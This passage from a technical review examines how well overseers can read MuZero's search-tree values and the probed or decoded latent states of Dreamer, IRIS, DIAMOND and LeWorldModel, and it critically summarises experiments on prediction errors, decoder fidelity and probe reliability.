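They tracked the errors over 500 recent and 500 early games of each game type, comparing the outputs for unrolled states with those for encoded states of the same moment. The errors generally grew with unrolling, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. In both board games they were larger for the second player's moves. In Pong they spiked at regular intervals because the model predicted points slightly too early or too late. For policies and values, these errors measure the difference between two outputs of the same network. A study by He and colleagues compared MuZero's values with real returns.

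Guei and colleagues report average squared errors and example pictures, but not the share of stones or objects that the decoder gets right at each depth. That share would be the most useful number for an overseer.

### Decoding a search tree

Guei and colleagues decoded the latent states in a Gomoku search tree and compared the results with the true boards. Legal positions decoded accurately. The decoded board was blurry in one line of play where the search placed a stone on an occupied point, which is allowed below the root. Boards were also blurry in lines that continued after Black had won.

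A blurred board can mean that the search made an illegal move, that it continued past the end of the game, or that the model's predictions became inaccurate, and an overseer cannot tell which from the blur alone. Legal positions also blur when they are unfamiliar or many steps ahead. Guei and colleagues illustrate the link between blur and leaving the real game with one tree, and do not measure how often legal and illegal nodes blur.

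The predicted values remained more accurate than the decoded images. In one line of play, White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the predicted value still favours Black. To test this more widely, Guei and colleagues unrolled the model through 500 recent games, from the opening to the final move, and then for another 100 steps. The predicted values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game.

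MuZero's training partly explains this. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the original MuZero to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. With a five-step unroll, this training covers at most five steps past the end of a game, and predictions beyond that are extrapolation.

The same test also shows that the model can predict the winner for longer than its latent states can be decoded into clear boards. Gomoku games usually last 30 to 40 moves, so the model had unrolled its state at least that many times by the final move and still gave the right result, whereas decoded boards were already blurry after 20 steps. This is consistent with the model being trained to predict outcomes. An overseer who relied on decoded boards would become unable to follow the plan well before the model stopped predicting the winner correctly.

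Late in a game, the search reaches these states past the end fairly often. Their share of the tree grows as the end approaches and as the search gets larger, because fewer legal continuations remain to explore.

### Do the errors average out?

The search scores an action by averaging over many simulations, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 average to zero, but if all four predictions are off by +0.2, their average is also off by +0.2.

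Guei and colleagues tested how much the errors in unrolled values cancel when averaged. They followed the moves actually played and compared the average value of N successive encoded states with the average value of the states obtained for the same N moments by unrolling 1 to N steps. They used N = 1, 15 and 30 to imitate searches of increasing depth.

In Go, the error fell sharply once N exceeded 1, probably because some values were too high and others too low. The error in Gomoku followed a similar trend but settled at around 0.2. In Pong, N made no difference, which suggests that the model's values there were consistently too high or too low, by a limited amount.

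These averages are taken along recorded lines, which are fixed in advance, whereas a real search returns to the actions that look best. An action whose value is overestimated gets extra visits, so the errors in a search's averages lean towards overestimates. Averages along recorded lines may therefore overstate how well the errors cancel in a real search.

Guei and colleagues add a theoretical argument based on UCT, a classic rule for tree search. UCT treats the choice at a node as a repeated choice between uncertain options, and picks the action with the highest

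X̄ᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where X̄ᵢ is the average result of action i so far, nᵢ is the number of times the search has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. As n grows, the chance of picking a suboptimal action goes to zero. With a learned model, each result is the true expected value μᵢ plus an error, so the average becomes

X̄ᵢ = μᵢ + Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the average error. If Δᵢ goes to zero as the search grows, the guarantee survives. Guei and colleagues assume that single errors tend to grow with depth while their average tends to shrink, and they base both assumptions on their measurements.

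The second assumption already includes most of the conclusion, and "tends to shrink" is weaker than "goes to zero". The paper's data meet the stronger condition in Go at most, since the average error stopped falling in Gomoku and never fell in Pong. Larger searches also add deeper states, which have larger individual errors.

Nor does a bigger search draw fresh, independent errors, because a single fixed network produces all the values and is likely to make similar mistakes in similar positions. Suppose that errors are zero on average across all positions, with a typical size σ, and that any two of them in the same search have correlation ρ. The typical size of their average over N values is then

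σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N )

With σ = 0.5 and no correlation, averaging 30 values reduces the error to 0.09. With a correlation of 0.36, the error falls only to 0.31, and more simulations cannot reduce it below 0.30.

The argument also relies on a guarantee for a different search rule. MuZero's rule can neglect a good move that has a very low prior, no matter how well the value errors cancel.

A more modest claim fits the evidence better. The search can still find the best action if errors do not change the ranking, which means that for every other action i

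μ_best − μᵢ > Δᵢ − Δ_best

Bounded errors in a model's value estimates can be harmless when they affect all moves equally, or when one move is far better than the rest. Guei and colleagues suggest something close to this when they write that the errors stay small enough for the values to guide planning. For example, if the best move is worth 0.6 and the next best 0.5, overrating both by 0.2 leaves their order the same. If the model overrates only the second by that much, the search ranks the wrong move first.

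Playing strength is a more direct test of whether the errors average out. Relative to their performance at 400 simulations, Go and Gomoku agents kept improving as the search grew, and Pong agents kept their near-perfect score. Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once searches reached thousands of simulations. If the errors averaged out to zero, very large searches should not weaken play. Guei and colleagues measured averaged errors only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, which they chose because the models for those games were comparatively robust. They did not measure whether the errors cancel in Breakout or Ms. Pacman.

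The original MuZero showed a milder version of the same difference. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it kept improving at Go with searches up to a hundred times longer than in training. Across the Atari games, its average score rose until about 100 simulations, then stayed nearly flat, with a slight decline. They too suspected that the model was less accurate on Atari.

The search corrects at most the averaged values, though Guei and colleagues describe all this as planning that corrects the model's errors. It never repairs a latent state, so a node with a wrong board stays wrong, and a good final move doesn't guarantee that the imagined positions behind it were right.

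### What a standard MuZero keeps

The main limitation of these results is that the decoder was trained together with the agent. Guei and colleagues don't describe any step that stops the decoder's gradients from reaching the rest of the network. They also report that sudden spikes in the decoder's loss seriously harmed play, which would be hard to explain unless those gradients reached the networks that the agent plays with. The latent states therefore adapted to be decodable. The experiment shows what MuZero can be trained to keep in its latent states with little loss of playing strength, but not what it keeps when trained without a decoder.

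Decoded Go boards were clear even when λ_d, the weight on the decoder loss, was 0.1. The mistakes below a weight of 1 were misplaced stones around a ko, a position where the rules forbid an immediate recapture that would repeat the board. In Breakout, decoded screens were mostly wrong with λ_d at 15 or below and much better from 25 upwards, and the consistency loss made them markedly clearer. Atari screens seem to need a much higher decoder weight than Go positions to be readable, as the original loss would lead one to expect, although a decoder with a low weight may also just learn more slowly.

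In tests by two groups, the decoder could not influence the agent. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero with and without the consistency loss, then froze each network before fitting a decoder. Encoded states decoded well in both cases, but unrolled states decoded into recognisable screens only when the agent had trained with the consistency loss. The agent trained without that loss is close to MuZero but not identical, since it kept EfficientZero's two other changes.

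Ye and colleagues attribute the decoder's failure to a shift between encoded and unrolled states, the same drift that de Vries and colleagues had plotted. They describe the decoder as learning to turn encoded states back into screens. If they never trained it on unrolled states, its failure on them could mean either that the information was lost or that it had moved to a part of the latent space where this decoder couldn't read it.

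Guei and colleagues note that their unrolled Atari screens look much better than these, and suggest that this is because their decoder weight is much higher. However, fitting a decoder to a frozen network cannot change the latent states. One would expect the improvement if joint training had changed the states themselves.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) ran the test closest to a probe of standard MuZero. It compared two agents on Chaser and Climber, Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. One agent trained with a reconstruction loss. The other was an ordinary MuZero with a decoder attached behind a stop-gradient, which lets the decoder learn from the latent state without changing it.

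In Chaser, the ordinary agent's latent state held the character's precise position at the current step but not five steps ahead. With the reconstruction loss, the latent state kept the position for several steps. This suggests that with MuZero's own loss, unrolled states can lose information about even the player's character within the training horizon. Anand and colleagues found this surprising because a value-equivalent model should, in theory, keep whatever matters for the task. They suggest that in complex environments, reward alone may be too weak a signal for the model to learn even what the task requires. Like the other decoding studies, theirs relies on example pictures.

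A more readable latent state did not always improve play. On levels the agents had not seen, the reconstruction loss raised the normalised score in Climber from 0.42 to 0.76, but in Chaser the score was 0.24 with or without it. The largest gain in Chaser, to 0.89, came from a loss for predicting future latent states, which involves no pictures.

No comparable test on a board game seems to exist. De Vries and colleagues plotted the latent states of a standard MuZero on MountainCar, and the other two groups worked with video games. The clear reconstructions of Go and Gomoku boards all come from agents trained to produce them. MuZero's loss gives good reason to expect that an ordinary Go agent also keeps most of the position, but confirming this would require training one with a decoder behind a stop-gradient and counting the stones the decoder gets right at each depth.

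## How accurate are the values MuZero predicts during search?

An overseer can read the values in MuZero's search tree without a probe or a decoder, but each value combines two kinds of prediction. In each simulation, MuZero adds up the rewards that its dynamics function predicts along a line of play, then adds the value that its prediction function gives for the last state. Either kind of prediction can be wrong, and different experiments have tested each.

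### Errors in the predicted rewards

He and colleagues tested the rewards. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land safely, and 20 on Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so every sequence of actions had one true outcome. For a sequence of h actions starting from the real state at time t, they defined

true value = Σ γᵏ · rₜ₊ₖ

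predicted value = Σ γᵏ · uₜᵏ

value prediction error = | true value − predicted value |

where both sums run from k = 0 to h − 1, rₜ₊ₖ is the real reward, and uₜᵏ is the reward the model predicts after encoding the state at time t and unrolling k steps.

Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. Suppose a sequence of eight actions would drop the pole after four steps, but the model predicts it will stay up for all eight. With a discount factor of 0.997, the true value is about 4.0 and the predicted value is about 7.9, so the error is about 3.9.

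He and colleagues scored a whole policy by averaging the differences over the action sequences the policy would produce, then taking the absolute value of that average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average, so a model can score well on a policy and still be wrong about single lines of play, which are what an overseer sees in a search tree.

For the agent's own behaviour, which had supplied the training data, the errors were close to zero over the shortest horizons and grew as the horizon lengthened. They appeared even though the longest horizons were no longer than those used in training, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. He et al. conclude that MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

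They then evaluated all 256 possible action sequences in each environment, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and throughout training. The trend seemed to strengthen as training went on, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable. For example, a well-trained Cart Pole agent rarely drops the pole, so its recent games contain few falls for the model to learn from.

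Many unlikely sequences are senseless, and an overseer might not care about them. For a more relevant comparison, He and colleagues used each saved model to evaluate policies from other stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, including those that performed better. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Over 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer. If a model doesn't predict a higher value for a better policy, searching deeper with that model won't help to find the policy.

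### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues tested how these errors affect planning by running the tree search with either the learned model or the true environment, and with either the learned policy prior or a uniform one. They also replaced the value network, the part of the prediction function that outputs values, with random play inside the model, so that the result depended more directly on the model.

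With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search in the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior lowered performance less in the true environment than in the learned model, and the drop shrank quickly as the number of simulations grew. In Breakout, removing the prior did not lower performance more in the learned model than in the true environment, so part of the failure there may come from unguided search itself.

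With the learned prior, search in the learned model beat the prior acting alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the true environment did. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the prior. The complete MuZero agent, which searches with its value network, did outperform its prior in Breakout during training, so the value network may have supplied most of the benefit of search there. However, the other searches used random play in place of the value network, and random play is a crude substitute.

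The prior helps protect the search from value errors because it imitates earlier searches, whose choices also produced the games that the model learned from. The model has therefore usually had plenty of data on actions with a high prior, and the search rule favours those actions. He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole on agents early in training. The simulated action sequences had smaller value errors with the learned prior than with the uniform one, and the visit counts stayed closer to the prior. This direct check covers one simple environment, but the link between likelihood and accuracy held in all three environments.

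### Errors in the value network

We can learn little about board games from the experiments on predicted rewards. In Go and chess, all rewards before the end of the game are zero, so until a simulated line reaches the end, its value comes entirely from the value network.

Hamrick and colleagues found that the value network is also unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes. They replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior, tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and picks the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when they used the true simulator instead of the learned model. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations try each action once. Choosing among them by value worked much worse than following the policy prior without search. Since the true simulator makes no prediction errors, the errors had to come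 from the value network, and Hamrick and colleagues infer that they are largest for low-probability actions.

AlphaZero has the same weakness, although it searches with the true rules. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compared AlphaZero's value predictions with the true game-tree value of every legal state, which is possible only in a small game. The agent played optimally, yet many of its values were badly wrong, and the errors were largest for states rarely or never visited in training. In one position, its policy picked a winning move while its value network predicted a loss. A better dynamics model would not by itself remove these errors.

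### How much does search change the decision?

An overseer also needs to know how much the agent's choice depends on the search. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and 9×9 Go, and varied where the agent used a full search. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy scores 0 and the complete agent scores 100.

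| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead for learning only) | 46.7 |
| Computing training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these, but not at test time | 90.3 |
| Everywhere, as in standard MuZero | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, by giving the policy better targets to imitate and better games to learn from. In six of the eight tasks, agents trained with full search kept at least 87% of their score when they acted from the prior alone. The exceptions were Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, and Go. Without search at test time, the Acrobot agents scored 32.6, and the Go agents won 40% of games instead of 72% against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program.

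In most of these tasks, the search at decision time usually selects the move the policy network would have made anyway. The tree's values can show what the search found in favour of that move, but changing them might not change the move. In Go and Acrobot, the search often changes the outcome, so an overseer can learn more from reading the tree.

Hamrick and colleagues found that replacing the learned model with the true simulator at test time raised the median score by only about 2 points. This seems to conflict with the large advantage He and colleagues found for the true environment in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the two groups used different tasks and networks. Hamrick and colleagues also kept the value network, so their searches depended less on long chains of predicted rewards.

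A better model helped more in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model gave slight gains up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the simulator gave somewhat larger gains, but the agents still scored well below agents trained directly on the new mazes, because their policy and value networks also had to cope with the new mazes.

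### What an overseer can take from the tree

Values on branches that the agent often follows deserve more trust than values on branches it rarely takes, but an overseer will often want to ask about the rare ones. Suppose an agent runs a machine and the overseer wants to know what would happen if the agent stopped and waited. If the agent almost never stopped during training, a low value for stopping may reflect a lack of data rather than a bad outcome. Adding a fixed margin to such values wouldn't correct them, because He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not whether MuZero tends to overrate or underrate rare actions.

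Visit counts in the search tree are an imperfect guide to which values to trust. An action with few visits has barely been evaluated, but search also visits overrated actions more often. The policy prior is a better sign of what the agent used to do in similar situations. In a situation unlike any in training, however, the prior is also an extrapolation, so a high prior no longer means that relevant data supports the value.

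One could reply that an overseer mainly wants to know what the agent is about to do and what it predicts will follow. MuZero's predictions are most accurate for likely actions a few steps ahead. A wrong value can also help explain a choice. If MuZero avoids an action because the search underrates it, the search tree records the estimate that led to the decision.

This reply is sound for explaining a decision, but it doesn't help an overseer who is considering an override, because forcing an action the agent would not have chosen moves it onto a branch where its predictions are less reliable. The reply also doesn't cover long plans, since errors grow with the horizon even for the agent's usual behaviour.

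### Flagging the values to distrust

A tree would be more useful if each value came with a measure of its reliability. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose one that needs no extra network. They estimate the value of one state several times, each time unrolling the model for a different number of steps k:

v̂ᵏ = (k predicted rewards, discounted and summed) + γᵏ · (predicted value of the state after k steps)

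If the model and the value network were both correct, the estimates would agree on average, so a large standard deviation across them is a warning sign. Filos and colleagues tested this measure on Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-style model, in five games with automatically generated levels. The standard deviation was low on training levels and higher on new ones, and training on more levels reduced it.

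MuZero's tree already stores the rewards and values needed for this calculation, but Filos and colleagues left applying it to tree search for future work. Their game experiments varied the level while the agent followed its own policy, so they don't show that the signal would detect a rare action in a familiar place. The signal can also miss errors, because the estimates can agree even when they are all wrong.

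Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, build uncertainty into the search itself. Each new node gets an estimate of how uncertain its predicted reward and value are, and the search passes these estimates back towards the root along with the values:

uncertainty of a line = uncertainty of its first reward + γ² · uncertainty of the rest

The method measures uncertainty as variance. To combine several simulations, it averages their standard deviations without assuming that the errors cancel. Oren and colleagues used it to steer agents towards unfamiliar actions. In Deep Sea, a grid with a single distant reward, a MuZero agent using the method solved versions that ordinary MuZero practically could not. They did not test the method as a tool for oversight, and they say that uncertainty is difficult to estimate in a learned latent space. If a latent state omits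 whatever is new about a situation, an uncertainty estimate computed from that state cannot reflect it.

Using such estimates in planning can lower returns. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) penalised plans when several value networks disagreed about their value. Adding this penalty to trained TD-MPC2 agents reduced their average return on eight humanoid-robot tasks from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the fall came from one task with unusually high returns, perhaps because the penalty multiplies the disagreement by the predicted value. The penalty barely changed the average return on eight other control tasks.

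### Other losses and random environments

He et al. warn that their conclusions don't carry over directly to agents trained with additional losses. They suggest that reconstruction or consistency losses might help a model generalise when data are scarce, by giving it more to learn from. Hamrick et al.'s results on Acrobot offer some support. Their agents earned essentially no reward when search was used only to compute training targets, but earned some when the model was also trained to reconstruct observations.

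An extra loss does not guarantee accurate values, however. TD-MPC2 learns to predict its own next latent state, yet *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it overestimated values by 15% on a simple hopping robot, 231% on a simulated dog, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the planner, which chooses the actions in the training data, and the separate learned policy whose return the value network estimates. Where the two would act differently, the data rarely correct the value network's mistakes. MuZero is less exposed to this problem because it trains its values on the results of its own search-guided play, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to it.

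The errors that He and colleagues measured probably come from limited data and imperfect training, not from MuZero's loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analysed a family of losses that includes MuZero's value loss. They found that minimising the loss with a deterministic model like MuZero's can recover correct values, even in an environment with random outcomes.

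The same training loss produces misleading values if the model samples random outcomes. Suppose a move leads to a win (+1) or a defeat (−1) with equal probability. Training compares the value of a sampled imagined outcome with that of a separately sampled real one, so an imagined win is paired with a real defeat half the time. The training loss is lowest when the network gives both outcomes a value of 0. This is the correct average, but an overseer who looked at the two branches would see no difference between winning and losing.

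## Which variables can be decoded from Dreamer and related world models?

Dreamer doesn't build a search tree when it acts, so an overseer has no list of values to read and must start from the latent state. Researchers have trained probes to decode maze layouts from Dreamer's recurrent model, ball positions from IRIS and DIAMOND, and object positions and angles from LeWorldModel.

### Maze layouts in Dreamer's memory

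In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) tested what a world model remembers using Memory Maze, a set of randomly generated mazes that the agent sees only in first person. The mazes range from 9×9 squares with three coloured objects to 15×15 squares with six. Most of the maze is out of sight at any moment, but the walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so a model that remembers what it has passed could know the full map.

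For each of these two sizes, Pasukonis and colleagues trained the RSSM of DreamerV2 on 29,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, produced by a scripted explorer. They then froze the model and trained one probe to predict which squares are walls and another to predict where the objects lie relative to the agent. They scored only the second half of each test trajectory, because a model cannot encode a maze before the agent has explored it.

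| What the probe reads | Walls, 9×9 | Walls, 15×15 | Object error, 9×9 | Object error, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the average) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM, standard training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| RSSM, memory carried over in training | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Network trained directly on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

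The wall scores are the share of squares predicted correctly, and the object scores are mean squared errors. Standard training starts every 48-step sequence with an empty memory, so it doesn't train the model to remember anything for longer than that. The improved version carries the memory over from one training sequence to the next.

The map decoded from the RSSM got 80.5% of the squares right in the large maze, but guessing the average already gets 78.3%, because many squares are the same in most mazes. The RSSM removed only about 10% of the remaining error there, compared with 69% in the small maze. Its memory of objects was better, with scores, converted to R², of about 0.74 in the small maze and 0.48 in the large one, compared with 0.28 and 0.13 from the current image alone.

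The agents' scores followed the same pattern. A Dreamer agent with the improved training collected 33.2 of a possible 34.8 objects per episode in the 9×9 maze, but only 5.6 of a possible 87.7 in the 15×15 maze. When Pasukonis and colleagues also trained the agent's world model to predict object positions, the score in a 13×13 maze rose from 21.4 to 37.3, so the low scores were due partly to forgetting and not only to poor navigation.

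The probe was powerful, with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. It also received the agent's true position and direction, because the model has no information about where the agent is on the map's grid. A linear probe did poorly on the walls of the small maze, but this doesn't show that the memory stores them in a complicated way. To place a remembered wall on a fixed map, a probe has to combine the memory with the agent's position and direction, and a linear probe cannot do this even if the memory stores the wall simply.

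Pasukonis and colleagues tested whether such a large probe could work out the map by itself from traces of past images. They trained the same probe on an untrained RSSM, and it scored only marginally above the constant guess. Adding more layers to the probe brought little further gain. The map of the small maze therefore seems to come from the model's training.

### The ball in Breakout and Pong

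Zhang probed the internal layers of IRIS and DIAMOND for things visible on the screen in frames from Breakout and Pong, whereas the maze probes targeted things that were out of sight. The linear probes used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The Breakout results, in R² at the best layer, were as follows:

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
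| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Raw pixels give the paddle's position and the game score just as well, so the ball is the informative case. An R² of 0.85 leaves a typical error of about 39% of the standard deviation of the ball's position, and an R² of 0.58 leaves about 65%. Both models' states therefore give the ball's horizontal position fairly well but only roughly give its height, which determines when it will reach the paddle.

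The gap between 0.85 and −1.31 exaggerates what the world model adds. The shuffled-label scores were well below 0, at about −0.5, which means that Zhang's probes were fitting noise. Overfitting may be worse on raw pixels, because a 64×64 colour screen has 12,288 values and each round of five-fold cross-validation trained on only 8,000 of the 10,000 frames. A more strongly regularised probe might decode the ball's position from pixels too. The untrained network also looks like a poor control, because it scored −1.14 even for the paddle, which is clearly visible in its input. We can still conclude that the ball's position can be decoded from the trained models better than chance, but we can't tell how much easier it is to decode from them than from the screen.

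In Pong, the linear scores for the ball were higher, at 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang attributes this to Pong's simpler scene, which has no bricks. The simpler scene might also make the ball easier to read from raw pixels, but Zhang gives control scores only for Breakout.

The two models differ in where the ball's position can be decoded. In IRIS, a probe already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout at the component that turns the screen into tokens. The scores barely change across the transformer's ten layers, peaking at 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals mainly with change over time, which a probe of single frames would miss.

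DIAMOND's network compresses the image to a narrow bottleneck and then expands it. Linear probes for the ball's horizontal position score as low as −1.45 in the early stages, 0.81 at the bottleneck and −0.27 in one of the later stages. A nonlinear probe still scores 0.91 at that later stage. Zhang's summary that the encoding is approximately linear therefore fits the bottleneck but not the whole network. An overseer who used a linear probe on the wrong layer would conclude that the layer did not encode the ball's position.

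These scores also come from real frames, so a high score does not guarantee that the object will remain in the model's predictions. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used frozen world models to generate games of Pong. The ball disappeared in a sequence from DreamerV3, and the player's paddle disappeared in one from DIAMOND.

### Does IRIS use the directions that the probes found?

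Zhang pushed hidden states in the middle of IRIS's transformer along the probes' directions. The size of the push correlated at 0.97 with the size of the change in the predicted tokens, for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

But the high correlation follows from the way KL divergence behaves. It is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the push:

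KL ≈ c · α²

where c depends on how sensitive the output is to that direction. For pushes spaced evenly from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is itself about 0.97. The figure would be much the same for a random direction, provided that direction had any effect on the output.

The constant c would be more informative, and it seems to be small. At α = 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, but it exceeded 1 when Zhang replaced the token covering the score and some of the bricks. Zhang infers from the difference between paddle and ball that the model relies more on the paddle. However, equally long pushes may not move the two objects equally far, so the two values aren't directly comparable. Zhang also didn't compare the pushes with pushes in random directions or check that the predicted ball moved the way it was pushed.

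*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) includes both of these checks, for a transformer that steers a taxi through a street network. In cases where the taxi was one move from its goal, the researchers edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection, also one move from the goal but requiring a different move. The network chose the right move for the new intersection in 93.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% when the edit used random intersections. Those edits used directions computed from average activations. Edits using directions taken from probes succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases.

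A direction that is good for reading a variable can be poor for steering. In a language model and a toy sequence model, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that unregularised probes tend to favour directions the network does not use. Zhang's probes may have the same fault, because the shuffled-label scores suggest they were weakly regularised.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (*RolloutFaith*, 2026) ran the missing comparison on DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, though on other tasks (Crafter, Cartpole and the platform game CoinRun). They used probes to compute a change that should make the next predicted frame more accurate, and compared it with random changes of the same size. In DreamerV3, the probe-based changes improved that frame's accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points more than the random ones, and in two of six cases they did worse. In DIAMOND, one method beat random changes by 3.05 points on CoinRun,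 but most of the other differences were close to zero.

Yao and colleagues got better corrections at the same place in the network by copying in the internal state computed from the real frame, which raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points in DIAMOND and by 0.5 to 2.7 points in DreamerV3. They fitted the probes on only 15 to 36 examples per task, so better-trained probes might correct more. So far, though, these results are little evidence that the model uses the direction a probe finds.

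### Positions, angles and speeds in LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel's latent states show what information self-prediction alone can preserve. Maes and colleagues probed them on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface, and on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. They compared the results with DINO-WM, a world model whose image encoder was pretrained on about 124 million images.

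The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect. Correlation is more lenient than R² because it ignores errors of scale and offset.

| Task | Variable | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Block position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Push-T | Block angle | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm | Cube position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
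| Robot arm | Hand position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot arm | Hand angle | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Robot arm | Joint velocity | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Robot arm | Cube angle | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Probes recover positions almost perfectly, but how well they recover rotation depends on the object. They recover the T-shaped block's angle well, perhaps because the block is large and its orientation is obvious. They can hardly recover the cube's angle at all. Probes on DINO-WM also do badly on it, so the images may not contain enough information to determine the angle, since a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn.

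The angle of the robot's hand is a clearer case of lost information. DINO-WM's score of 0.92 shows that the angle is visible in the images, but it can barely be decoded from LeWorldModel's latent state. DINO-WM's latent state is much larger, with about 200 times as many tokens per image, while LeWorldModel compresses each image to 192 numbers.

Joint velocity can be partly decoded. LeWorldModel encodes one image at a time, and a single image shows no motion. The arm's pose can still give clues to its speed because one scripted method produced all the recordings. DINO-WM captures many more of these clues than LeWorldModel does. To read velocities from LeWorldModel, an overseer would do better to probe several successive latent states together.

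### A readable position and a poor plan

A world model with better probe scores doesn't always plan better. In TwoRoom, the agent is a dot that has to reach a goal, often through a door into another room. A linear probe recovers the dot's position with a correlation of 0.996 from LeWorldModel and 0.824 from DINO-WM. Yet LeWorldModel reached only about 87% of its goals, while DINO-WM and PLDM, another world model, reached between 97% and 100%. Maes and colleagues conclude that the gap must come from the dynamics model or the planning procedure, not from a less informative latent state.

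An independent reproduction, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), supports the probe result, recovering the position with an R² of 0.998. The planning gap is less certain, because Singh's own version of the model reached 94% of goals and the original weights reached 84%, in tests of only 50 episodes each.

In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), Singh traced failures on distant goals to the way the planner compares states. It scores a plan by

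cost = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

where ẑ is the latent state predicted at the end of the plan and z_goal is the latent state of the goal image. All 192 numbers count equally in this distance, whereas a probe can pick out the few combinations that encode position. Singh found that the latent distance stops growing once the dot is about 80 units from the goal, and beyond about 120 units it shrinks. The planner can therefore move away from the goal and score this as progress.

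Singh then changed only the cost, replacing it with the distance between the two positions that a linear probe decoded. For goals 100 steps away, success rose from 26% to 88%, and on the original weights from 14% to 70%. The latent state already contained the position, but the planner wasn't using it properly. This explains less of the original gap than these gains suggest, because the 87% figure appears to come from goals only 25 steps away, where the new cost made no real difference.

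Singh also describes a case in which a position probe scored well while planning failed. For three training runs, the planner was tested by mistake on a low-resolution copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same as the real one. It did worse than random actions, although the probe's R² was 0.99 throughout. On Push-T, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working variants of LeWorldModel. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

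### Linear, nonlinear and missing

A linear probe is usually enough to decode the position of a large, clearly visible object, such as a paddle, a block or a robot's hand. An overseer could monitor these positions with little computation, but could often get them from the camera image as well. The probe is more useful for unrolled states, which have no image to check, but nearly all the scores above come from encoded states.

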